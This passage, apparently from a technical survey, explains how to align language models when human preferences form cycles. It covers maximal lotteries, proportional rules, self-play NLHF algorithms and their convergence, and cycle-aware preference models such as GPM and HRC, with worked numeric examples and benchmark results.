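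The distortion results describe worst cases, and the lottery can do worse than a reward on a particular population. Suppose each of the 100 annotators gets utility 1 from a first choice, 0.5 from a second and 0 from a third. Always giving A then yields an average utility of 0.575, while the lottery yields 0.50. The distortion results are a good reason to prefer the lottery when a developer knows nothing about how strong people's preferences are, but a weaker reason when annotators can report this.

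### When 51% take everything

With two responses and a 51–49 vote, the lottery always picks the majority's choice. Kim and colleagues object that this ignores nearly half the population, and that a tiny change in the votes completely reverses the policy's behaviour.

A maximal lottery is guaranteed not to lose on average to any other policy. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, it must therefore always give the majority's choice, because a policy that sometimes gives the minority's choice loses on average to one that never does. But the loss is tiny, since an even mixture still wins 49.5% of the time against the majority's choice. Giving up half a percentage point to serve the other 49% seems like a good trade on a question of taste or values, and a pure maximal lottery is unsuitable for someone who wants to make it.

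A KL penalty makes the resulting distribution less extreme. Suppose the payoff is the preference probability, the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, and τ is 0.01. The equilibrium is then about 73–27, compared with 98–2 for a Bradley–Terry reward at the same τ. But the result depends on the reference policy as well as the votes.

Another approach is to show users more than one answer. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) let a model produce k responses, from which the user picks a favourite. They ask how often a random user would prefer at least one of these to the single response of any rival model. The best possible guarantee is k/(k + 1), or 80% for four responses. Sampling repeatedly from an NLHF policy cannot guarantee more than about 50%, however large k is, because extra copies of the majority's choice do not help the minority.

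The method reaches the optimum by training on a game with k + 1 players, in which each player tries to produce the response people prefer over all the others. This keeps the policy varied, and the k responses are then sampled from it independently. The method suits writing and brainstorming, where reading several drafts is natural. It is less useful for an agent that must take one action, unless another model can predict which response the user would have picked.

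### Near-copies and close votes

Exact clones are harmless, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-clones can affect the lottery no matter how similar they are. In the running example, suppose someone adds a polished version of C that 51% prefer to the original, with all other votes the same. The new version gets all of C's 4/7 probability, and the original drops to zero. Users would hardly notice, since they would get nearly the same answer equally often.

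Close votes are more of a problem. Suppose 51% prefer A to B, so the lottery always gives A. Someone then adds a paraphrase of B that 51% prefer to both A and B. The lottery now always gives the paraphrase, even though as few as 2% of people may prefer A to B but the paraphrase to A. Merging similar responses before counting the votes would avoid this reversal, if the developer can decide which responses count as similar.

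### Shifts in the mix of annotators

The lottery's probabilities change smoothly until a majority reverses, then jump. If four of the 25 annotators who rank C, A, B swap their first two choices, the majority for C over A shrinks to 51% and the lottery picks C 65% of the time. If six swap, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the lottery never picks C.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for lotteries over whole language models, an alternative to a leaderboard. In its example, people who write prompts in English prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80–20. People who write prompts in Spanish agree on the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80–20. If 51% of the votes come from the English group, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the lottery always selects it, even though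 it wins only 20% of the time against model 3 in the Spanish group.

The robust lottery maximises the worst expected margin across opponents and a range of plausible annotator mixes. A radius ρ sets how much of the weight may move between groups. At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 it maximises the worst expected margin in any single group. In the example, setting ρ = 1 gives model 1 a probability of 2/3 and model 2 a probability of 1/3, which raises the lowest win rate in either group from 20% to 40%. Model 2 is included because both groups prefer it to model 3, even though both also prefer model 1 to model 2.

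The drawback is that no group gets the full 50% guarantee. Khalaf and colleagues found a similar trade-off in votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which they grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery put nearly all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger values of ρ spread the weight over several models, improved held-out win rates for the worst-served groups and modestly lowered them for the best-served ones. The gap between win rates on the votes used for fitting and on held-out votes also shrank from about 6 percentage points to 2.

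A robust lottery needs group labels and protects only the groups that the developer recorded. LMArena's data labeled people only by the language of their prompts, which is a crude proxy for what they want from a model.

### One question, several answers

Users may reasonably expect the same question to get the same answer. Under the lottery, two colleagues who ask for the same advice could receive conflicting recommendations, and so could one person who asks twice. The lottery is also fair only before the draw, because in a cycle a majority would always have preferred a different response to the one drawn.

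A developer can remove some of the inconsistency by sampling one response for each user and prompt and reusing it. The proportions across the population stay the same, and no user sees the answer to a prompt change. Two users could still get different answers, so this does not help where people need to be treated alike, such as when a model decides whether to refuse a request. In those cases, a single winner with a stated tie-break is easier to defend. The variation is useful for creative work. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from a mixture of policies counters trained models' tendency to repeat a few high-reward responses.

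### Drawing a random annotator's favourite

The simplest proportional rule, which voting theorists call random dictatorship, draws an annotator at random and returns that person's favourite response. For the 100 annotators, it gives the responses probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, the same as when a random annotator breaks ties. The rule satisfies monotonicity, and nobody gains by misreporting, because a person's ranking matters only when that person is drawn.

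The rule ignores everything below first place, so a response that everyone ranks second never appears. It also reproduces fringe preferences, so if 2% of annotators like an abusive reply best, 2% of users get one. And it lacks the lottery's guarantee, since a policy that always gives A beats it 55% of the time.

Pairwise votes do not contain enough information to apply random dictatorship. Before anyone changes their ranking, the second group of 100 annotators has the same pairwise vote shares as the first, but its favourites split 45%, 20% and 35%. Kim and colleagues prove that no method that uses only pairwise preference probabilities can reproduce random dictatorship. When each prompt has only a handful of responses, the obvious solution is to ask annotators for their favourite.

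### Population-proportional alignment

When only pairwise data are available, Kim and colleagues use an approximation. If 55% of people prefer C to A, at most 45% can rank A first. More generally, the share who rank a response first cannot exceed its lowest vote share against any opponent. For A, B and C, these limits are 45%, 30% and 40%. Their rule makes each response's probability proportional to its limit, which gives 39%, 26% and 35%.

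The limits sum to 1.15, so each response gets at least 1/1.15, or 87%, of its proportional share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the votes without knowing anyone's ranking. With two responses the result is exactly proportional, so a 51–49 vote gives a 51–49 policy. With many responses the guarantee can be weak, because no method that uses pairwise data can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share in every case, where M is the number of responses.

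Proportionality also conflicts with always picking a Condorcet winner, since any response with first-place support must get some probability. A second version of the rule multiplies each response's probability by e^(βu), where u is that response's upper limit, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Raising β gradually moves the policy towards the minimax winner, which is A for the 100 annotators.

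Kim and colleagues tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. For each film, they divided the probability it received by the share of people who ranked it first, and they used the lowest ratio as the measure of proportionality. The proportional rule scored 0.49, while Borda and the maximal lottery both scored zero. However, the proportional rule won only 60% of comparisons against a policy that picks films uniformly at random, compared with 78% for Borda and 77% for the maximal lottery.

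They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The same trade-off appeared on synthetic questions about colours. The differences were smaller on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of general instructions for which GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences. For groups defined by expertise, the proportionality score was 0.14, compared with 0.13 for ordinary DPO. The method therefore works clearly on small, fixed sets of options, but there is little evidence yet that it makes open-ended answers more proportional.

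### Preference matching and its limits

Preference matching aims to make the policy's output reflect people's choice probabilities, so if people prefer one response to another 70–30, the policy produces the two in a 70–30 ratio. Xiao, Li and colleagues achieve this with an entropy bonus when a Bradley–Terry reward fits the population's preferences.

Shi and colleagues prove that no NLHF-type game with a smooth, learnable payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches the target distribution, even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. For example, Bradley–Terry preferences with distinct rewards always have a Condorcet winner. A game whose payoff always selects the Condorcet winner therefore gives that response every time, while the target gives every response some probability.

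Neither a policy nor a Bradley–Terry reward can match the 100 annotators' vote odds on all three pairs, because the odds around the cycle do not multiply to 1. A developer can instead make the policy match the odds implied by a fitted reward, but those odds already differ from the votes.

The next table compares the options for the 100 annotators. In the last column, a second choice again counts as half a first choice, and a third choice counts as zero.

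| Policy | A | B | C | Lowest win rate against a fixed response | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 0.575 |
| Maximal lottery | 29% | 14% | 57% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Random annotator's favourite | 45% | 30% | 25% | 45% | 0.51 |
| Population-proportional rule | 39% | 26% | 35% | 47% | 0.51 |
| Matching the fitted reward | 40% | 29% | 31% | 46% | 0.51 |

The win rates differ by only five points because the majorities in this cycle are fairly narrow. In the classic paradox, a fixed response wins 33% of the time against the one that beats it, so mixing helps more. The choice among the mixed policies here depends mainly on whether a developer wants protection against every rival response or a policy that reflects how many people favour each response.

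## Training by self-play when no response is best

A linear program can find the maximal lottery for three responses, but a language model can write too many responses to list. NLHF instead approaches the same equilibrium by training the policy against itself. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, a preference model or an AI judge compares them, and training raises the probability of those that win most often.

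### The objective and one algorithm

Munos and colleagues apply the usual KL penalty to both players in the game. The policy π solves

max over π, min over π': P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref),

where P(π ≻ π') is the chance that a response from π beats one from π'. Because the penalty applies to both sides, the game stays symmetric and both players use the same policy at the equilibrium. That policy satisfies

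π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π*)/τ) / Z.

This is the formula for the best policy in ordinary reward training, except that the reward of y is its win rate against π* itself.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, describe an algorithm called Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). Without the details of its loss function, one round goes like this:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy π_t.
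2. Estimate the preference probability for each pair. The reward r_t(y) is the average win rate of y against the other samples.
3. Set a target for the next policy, π_t(y) · e^(s·r_t(y)) / Z, where s is the step size.
4. Nobody can compute Z, because it sums over every possible response, but it cancels within a pair. Train the network until log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y')) is close to s(r_t(y) − r_t(y')).
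5. Start again with new responses from the new policy.

Each response still gets a single reward in each round, so the rewards rank the responses. But the rewards change as the opponent changes between rounds, so no fixed reward has to fit the whole cycle of preferences.

### Why the plain update circles

The next table shows this update for the 100 annotators, with s = 10 and exact preference probabilities. The policy starts with probability 1/3 on each response. The last three columns give each response's reward against the policy in that row.

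| Round | A | B | C | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 51% | 22% | 26% | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 66% | 3% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 11 | 5% | 2% | 93% | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 7% | 77% | 15% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

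The first rewards are the Borda scores, so A becomes more likely. The policy then moves to C, then to B and back to A, the same order as in repeated training on a fitted reward.

Smaller steps slow the policy's movement around the loop, but its path never closes. Let π* = (2/7, 1/7, 4/7) be the equilibrium without a penalty, and let m_t(y) = r_t(y) − 1/2.

1. Substituting the update into KL(π* ‖ π_t) shows that this distance changes in each round by log Σ π_t(y)e^(s·m_t(y)) − s Σ π*(y)m_t(y).
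2. The equilibrium gives every response some probability, so it exactly breaks even against any policy. The second sum is therefore zero.
3. The current policy ties with itself, so the average of m_t under π_t is also zero. The exponential function curves upwards, so the average of e^(s·m_t) is at least 1 and its logarithm is never negative.

The policy therefore never gets closer to the equilibrium. Step 2 changes if there is a Condorcet winner, because the winner beats the current policy on average, and small enough steps bring the policy closer to it. Circling is a problem only on prompts where the equilibrium mixes several responses.

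### Averaging, a penalty or an optimistic step

The average of the first 20 policies in this run, from the start to round 19, is 27% A, 20% B and 53% C. The strongest opponent wins 51.3% of the time against this average, compared with 64.7% against the policy from round 17. Averaging works because no response can hold a large average margin over the past policies for long. A response that keeps winning keeps gaining probability, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

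DNO's convergence guarantee applies to this average. Deploying the average would mean storing the network from every round and picking one at random for each answer. Chen, Zhou and colleagues therefore look for guarantees about the final policy in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025).

A KL penalty can make the final policy settle. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, write the penalised update for image models, and the same formula applies to text:

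π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(τs) · π_t(y)^(1 − τs) · e^(s·r_t(y)).

With τ = 0.05 and a step size of s = 10, the reference policy and the previous policy get equal weight. The policy trained on the 100 annotators' preferences starts at equal thirds and moves to 57% A, 13% B and 31% C in round 2, then to 44%, 10% and 46% in round 4. By round 8 it is at 44%, 16% and 40%, close to its final 43%, 15% and 42%. The pull towards the reference policy shrinks the cycle faster than the steps widen it. At τ = 0.01, a step size of 10 is still too large, and the policy keeps cycling.

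The third remedy, the optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), needs no penalty. In a cycle, the best direction turns as the policy moves, so a step along the current direction lands outside the loop. OMWU therefore first takes a trial step using the win rates from the previous trial. It then measures win rates against the trial policy and uses them to take the real step from the original position. Near the equilibrium of the running example, with s = 2, the plain update widens the loop by about 0.6% per round and OMWU shrinks it by about 0.6%. At that rate, OMWU takes about 120 rounds to halve the distance to the equilibrium, far more than the three rounds that most language model experiments run.

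### What the methods guarantee

The usual measure is the duality gap. Without a penalty, it is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds 50%. The rates below give the number of rounds needed to reduce the gap to δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. Most come from a comparison by Chen, Zhou and colleagues.

| Method | What it changes | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | The opponent is a blend of the current and reference policies | The final policy, to the penalised equilibrium |
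| SPO | One policy earns its win rate against its own samples | The average |
| SPPO | Fits changes in log-probability to estimated win rates | The average, in about 1/δ² rounds |
| INPO | Learns from pairs without estimating win rates, and adds a pull towards the reference | The penalised equilibrium, with suitable step sizes |
| MPO | Pulls towards an anchor policy that it replaces from time to time | The final policy, in about 1/δ² rounds |
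| ONPO | Predicts the next opponent | The average, in about 1/δ rounds |
| EGPO | Takes a trial step before each real one | The final policy, in about 1/δ rounds |
| OMWU | Takes optimistic steps without a penalty | The final policy, in about log(1/δ) rounds after a burn-in |

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents SPO. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) notes that the pull towards the reference policy distinguishes INPO from SPPO.

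OMWU has the fastest rate in the table, but the theorem behind it holds only if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability (full support) and s times the largest distance of any preference probability from 1/2 is below 1/2. In the running example, the equilibrium has full support and the largest distance is 0.20, so s must be below 2.5. But adding one response that everybody ranks last breaks full support, and a language model can always produce such a response, so the theorem as stated covers almost no real prompt. The bound on the burn-in also grows quickly as the smallest equilibrium probability shrinks. In simulations with 10 and 100 responses, OMWU came closer to the equilibrium than the other methods, but Chen, Zhou and colleagues lacked the resources to try it on a language model.

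Most of these proofs treat the policy as a list of probabilities that training can set freely. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) instead analyse policies with parameters, as in a neural network. They show that the simplest self-play gradient method is the same as online IPO, and that its final policy converges to the penalised equilibrium if the penalty is strong enough. This fits the earlier finding that online IPO circles when nothing anchors it. If a recent copy of the policy is added as a second anchor, the penalty no longer has to be strong. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a slowly moving average of the network's weights for this second anchor. The proofs still assume that the gradient is large whenever an opponent can exploit the policy, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

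Convergence proofs also usually assume that the preference probabilities are known, but a real learner only sees comparisons between the responses it samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially in 1/τ, because the policy almost never writes the response that would expose its weakness. At τ = 0.01, the paper's bound gives INPO at least a 50% chance of failing even after nine billion samples. The paper's method, ENPO, avoids the exponential growth by also sampling from an opponent chosen to reveal poorly explored parts of the game. ENPO's guarantee covers the average policy or the best policy from the run, but not the last one.

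### How the penalty shifts the equilibrium

A penalised method converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which isn't the maximal lottery. The next table gives that equilibrium for the 100 annotators when the reference policy produces the three responses equally often.

| τ | A | B | C | Strongest opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 52.3% |
| 0.05 | 43% | 15% | 42% | 50.9% |
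| 0.01 | 33% | 13% | 54% | 50.4% |
| No penalty | 29% | 14% | 57% | 50.0% |

The bias depends heavily on the reference policy, though it looks harmless here. If the reference produces C only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives C a probability of 2%, while the maximal lottery gives it 57%.

The definition of the equilibrium also limits how often any response can beat the penalised equilibrium. For a response y, the limit is 1/2 + τ log(1/π_ref(y)). With three equally likely responses and τ = 0.01, this is 51.1%. But a 200-token answer can easily have a probability of e^(−100) under the reference policy, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it uninformative. Whether a penalised policy is hard to beat in practice therefore has to be tested empirically. The penalty may still be useful despite its bias, because it also keeps the policy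 near fluent text and away from responses on which the preference model is unreliable.

### A leader and a follower

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, change the game so that a leader policy answers first and a follower policy sees that answer before writing its own. The follower is trained to write an answer that people prefer to the leader's, and the leader is trained to lose as rarely as possible. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Because the follower sees the actual answer, the leader gains nothing by randomising, so without a penalty there is always a solution in which neither player randomises.

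For the 100 annotators, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The leader then has a 45% chance of winning with A, 30% with B and 40% with C, so it always gives A. The leader is following the minimax rule, so in the earlier example with 300 annotators it would choose D, which a majority ranks last.

The follower is more useful when a user can ask for another answer. Calling it repeatedly gives A, then C, then B. The first answer is the favourite of 45% of the annotators, the first two include the favourite of 70%, and all three include every annotator's favourite. One, two and three independent draws from the maximal lottery would include a random annotator's favourite 31%, 50% and 63% of the time. But much of this advantage comes from never repeating an answer, which a model could learn without a game.

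Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a reward-based method, with Nash-MD and with their own method, which has a leader and a follower. A preference model fitted to the HelpSteer2 data guided the self-play training and also scored the comparisons between policies. Nash-MD beat the reward-based policy 61% of the time. The leader tied with Nash-MD, and the follower beat Nash-MD 59% of the time but requires a second generation. In a larger run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.6% for the follower, 35.0% for the leader and 8.8% for the starting model. However, the follower's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, was 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5%. Their method has a guarantee for the average policy but not yet for the final one.

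### Solving the game at answer time

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) describes two methods that solve a small game for each prompt instead of retraining the model. The first, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses from the model, compares every pair with a preference model, uses a linear program to find the maximal lottery over the responses, and draws the answer from that lottery. The second, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with self-play updates over the same N responses and averages the resulting policies. Averaging takes little compute because each policy is a list of N probabilities.

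The model may never write an important response. If it produces C 1% of the time, there is a 53% chance that none of 64 samples is C. The lottery would then always pick A, if A is among the samples.

The duality gap is provably at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's error and C measures how well the original model covers the possible responses. Provably, no method that only reweights samples can do much better in the worst case. But C is at least as large as the number of possible responses, so the bound is uninformative for open-ended text. The method also requires many comparisons, because 64 responses form 2,016 pairs for every prompt.

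In tests on 100 prompts per dataset, an AI judge compared the models' answers with reference answers. Best-of-Nash raised the expected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 62.9% to 73.5% on summarisation, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, Best-of-Nash reached 50.5%, compared with about 41% for one epoch of Nash-MD training with the same preference model. Longer training might have closed that gap.

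### Do the gains come from handling cycles?

Self-play methods often do well on benchmarks. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in the original NLHF experiments, a Nash-MD policy beat one trained by RLHF 59.8% of the time on summarisation. But self-play also uses fresh responses in every round, a different loss and different step sizes, any of which could improve a model even if preferences never formed a cycle.

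Tsai and colleagues tested the practical version of DNO. Over three rounds, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. To save comparisons, GPT-4o scores all the responses to a prompt from 0 to 6 in this version, and the model trains on pairs whose scores differ enough. Scores form a ranking, so the training pairs for a prompt cannot contain a cycle, and handling cycles cannot explain the gains.

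Their ablations suggest that the data explains the result instead. The result fell by 6 to 10 points when they removed GPT-4o's answers from the candidates, dropped the pairs from earlier rounds, or accepted only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won. Varying the number of sampled responses from 1 to 7 changed the result by at most 2.1 points. These are single runs, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge. The answers also became longer, and Mistral's grew to more than five times their original length.

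Nan and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, with three training runs for each setting. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with XPO (which assumes a Bradley–Terry reward), INPO, and DENPO (a practical version of ENPO). All three methods used the same number of prompts and received feedback from the same reward model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4o-mini, and win rates on Arena-Hard.

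| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step | 53.7% | 50.8% |
| INPO, step eight times larger | 30.2% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, default step | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| DENPO, step eight times larger | 58.3% | 55.1% |

INPO beat the reward-based method by more than six points on AlpacaEval, but feedback from a reward model cannot contain cycles within a prompt, so the advantage must come from how the methods sample and optimise. Changing the step size and weakening the KL penalty together moved INPO's score by 23 points, several times the gap between INPO and XPO. Tuning one method more carefully than the other could easily produce a gap of that size.

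Hosseini and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They kept the responses and the preference model fixed and chose the answer either by maximal lottery or by Borda score.

| Dataset | Best-of-Nash | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 48.8% | 45.7% |

With 100 prompts per dataset, differences of one to three points could be chance. The two rules mostly agreed because in 73.8% of the sets of 64 responses, the Borda winner was also a Condorcet winner, which the maximal lottery picks with certainty. Hosseini and colleagues reply that this agreement reflects the data and does not make the equilibrium redundant, since Borda has no guarantee on the remaining sets. That is fair, but it also means an average over ordinary prompts can reveal little about cycles. In another of their tests, Best-of-Nash beat a Bradley–Terry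 reward model by 68% to 64%. The gap may reflect a more accurate preference model. Applying Borda to the same pairwise predictions would have shown how much of it came from the equilibrium.

The simple colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues is still the clearest evidence that self-play training can learn a mixture of responses when preferences form a cycle. A stronger test would use prompts where repeated human votes have confirmed a cycle. It would train two policies on the same fresh responses and votes, one with a refitted reward and the other by self-play on win rates. If self-play handles cycles better, its policy should be harder for any single response to beat on those prompts, but no better than the other policy on other prompts.

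## Preference models that keep the cyclic part

Self-play can follow a preference cycle only if the model that supplies the preferences can represent one. A judge that reads two responses together can represent cycles, but it needs a separate comparison for every pair, or 2,016 comparisons for 64 responses. Several newer models represent cycles with much less computation by giving each response a few numbers instead of one. Whether representing cycles is worthwhile depends on how much of the preferences a single reward fails to capture.

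### Splitting preferences into two parts

A complete set of vote shares splits into a part that a ranking explains and a part that only circulates. This is a simple case of the Hodge decomposition in mathematics. David Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to games in 2019, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* uses their result to design a preference model. If every response counts equally, the split goes like this:

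1. For each pair, take the lead φ(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − 1/2, which is half the majority margin.
2. Give each response a score f(y), its average lead over all responses, including a lead of zero over itself. This is its Borda score minus 1/2.
3. The ranking part of the lead is f(y) − f(z).
4. The circulating part is the remainder, φ(y, z) − f(y) + f(z).

For any response, the circulating part averages to zero over all opponents, and no other split has this property. The average of φ(y, z) over z is f(y), which cancels the −f(y) term, and the scores f(z) average to zero because φ(z, y) = −φ(y, z).

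For the 100 annotators, the scores are 0.050 for A, −0.033 for B and −0.017 for C.

| Pair | Lead | Ranking part | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.200 | 0.083 | 0.117 |
| B over C | 0.100 | −0.017 | 0.117 |
| C over A | 0.050 | −0.067 | 0.117 |

The ranking parts sum to zero around the triple, so the circulating parts add up to the total lead of 0.35, or about 0.117 each. The fitted Bradley–Terry reward was wrong by almost exactly this amount on every pair. It reversed two majorities because on those pairs the ranking part is smaller than the circulating part and has the opposite sign.

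### What the size of the circulating part means

The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the leads, so a developer can calculate the share of the variation that a single score discards.

| Preferences among three responses | Circulating part per pair | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Classic paradox | 0.167 | 100% |
| The 100 annotators | 0.117 | 78% |
| The same group after ten people swap C and A, which removes the cycle | 0.083 | 40% |
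| Bradley–Terry preferences with rewards 2, 1 and 0 | 0.027 | 1% |

The third row shows that the circulating part can be large without a Condorcet cycle, so the developer still has to check whether a reward also gets the order wrong.

The last row is not zero because Bradley–Terry rewards add up in log-odds, not in probabilities. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that Bradley–Terry data have no cyclic part if the split uses log-odds. For the 100 annotators, using log-odds discards 76% of the variation, almost the same as using probabilities. Log-odds are better for testing a Bradley–Terry reward, but they become infinite when a vote is unanimous, so small samples need some smoothing.

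With many responses, a developer can look for the triple with the largest sum of leads in one direction around it. Koriyama and Liang prove that any single score must be wrong on some pair by at least a third of that sum, and that the best single score is not wrong on any pair by more than the whole sum.

The comparison distribution affects how the circulation is split among the pairs, but not its sum. If annotators see C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, the circulating parts become 0.21 for A over B and 0.07 for each of the other pairs, which still add up to 0.35. Changing how often each response appears can change the winner, as it did for the fitted reward, but it can't remove the circulation.

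Sampling error matters less here than for a cycle count. If a separate sample of 100 people judged each pair, the 0.117 would have a standard error of about 0.028. That would be strong evidence of circulation, even though the 55% majority that completes the cycle could easily be due to chance.

### Vectors in place of rewards

The General Preference Model (GPM), from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each response a vector instead of a single reward. In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, and the score of y against z is

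s(y ≻ z) = y₁z₂ − y₂z₁, with P(y ≻ z) = σ(s(y ≻ z)).

This product is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the responses changes only the sign. It equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the sine of the angle from y to z. A response therefore beats any response whose vector lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle, because each beats the next.

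Placing A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240°, with lengths of 0.70, 1.41 and 0.33, reproduces all the vote shares of the 100 annotators. The score of A against B is then 0.70 × 1.41 × sin 120°, or about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% share. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every response y has the vector (r(y), 1), since the score of y against another response z then reduces to r(y) − r(z).

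The model treats a longer vector as several planes, computes a score in each, and adds the scores. With enough planes, it can represent any table of pairwise preferences for a fixed set of responses. The language model reads each response once, so 64 responses need 64 passes through the network, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute. Skew-symmetry also removes position bias and ensures that the predictions for "y over z" and "z over y" sum to 1, as Smith consistency requires.

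The working version fixes every vector's length at 1 and scales each plane according to the prompt. With a single plane, it cannot fit the 100 annotators exactly, because the majority for A over B is too large relative to the other two majorities. A second plane makes an exact fit possible because it can hold the length that a vector doesn't use in the first.

The main test used four sets of artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback. A GPM based on Gemma-2B correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in each set, compared with 50.0% to 62.9% for a Bradley–Terry model. The abstract likens the Bradley–Terry result to random guessing. However, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses, and a ranking can match two of the three preferences in a cycle, so its maximum accuracy is about 67%, and three of the four results come close to that. The test comparisons also came from the same dataset as the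 training pairs. The experiment confirms that a GPM can learn cycles that were deliberately added to the data.

GPM's results on ordinary data are less clear. On RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses, the best GPM based on Gemma-2B scored 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. When *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained both, the scores were 81.0% and 79.8%, so most of the original gap may have come from a weak baseline. In policy training, GPM raised the plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 but made the answers longer. After three rounds, Bradley–Terry had the higher length-corrected win rate in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

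### Adding a reward back

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* criticizes GPM for mixing ranking and circulation in the same vectors. With only one plane, GPM cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, as y₄ does in the earlier table of four responses. The vectors in the cycle must surround the origin, but a response can beat only those within half a turn of it in one direction.

Two planes are enough for this example, with the cycle in one and overall quality in the other. The paper also argues that for any fixed number of planes, some cycles make it impossible to represent a dominant response as well. Its proof uses a cycle that repeats the same circle in every plane, but a model could represent that cycle in one plane and use the others for the dominant response. The objection is decisive for a single plane, but with more planes it mainly concerns how easily training finds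 a suitable arrangement.

The proposed solution is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds a reward to the vector score:

s(y ≻ z) = r(y) − r(z) + (skew-symmetric product of the vectors).

In HRC, one language model feeds two output heads, one for the reward and one for a vector of length 1. A gate scales the vector part depending on the prompt. Rewards of 0.22, −0.15 and −0.07, with three evenly spaced vectors scaled by 0.56, reproduce every vote share for the 100 annotators. HRC therefore needs only three numbers per response in this example, compared with four for GPM with vectors of length 1.

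On synthetic data where one dominant response beats a cycle of others, HRC learned the dominant response faster than GPM with two planes did and ended with higher accuracy. GPM with one plane failed, as expected from the geometry.

HRC comes with a training schedule called Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). It starts with the ranking part and gradually brings in the circulating part, on the theory that a policy should learn general quality before finer trade-offs. In round t, the score is

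s_t = (1 + λ/√t) · (ranking part) + (1 − λ/√t) · (circulating part).

With the default λ = 1, the circulating part has weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42 in the first three rounds, and the ranking part has weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58. The average policy provably converges to the equilibrium of the full preferences over many rounds, but the experiments stopped after three.

The table shows RewardBench 2 results for the preference models, and AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-corrected) and Arena-Hard results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with them. All the preference models use Gemma-2B. SPPO is the ordinary self-play method without a schedule.

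| Preference model and training | RewardBench 2 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 55.9% | 40.1% | 40.9% |
| GPM with two planes, SPPO | 56.4% | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| HRC with two planes, SPPO | 57.1% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| HRC with two planes, DSPPO | 57.1% | 44.75% | 46.8% |

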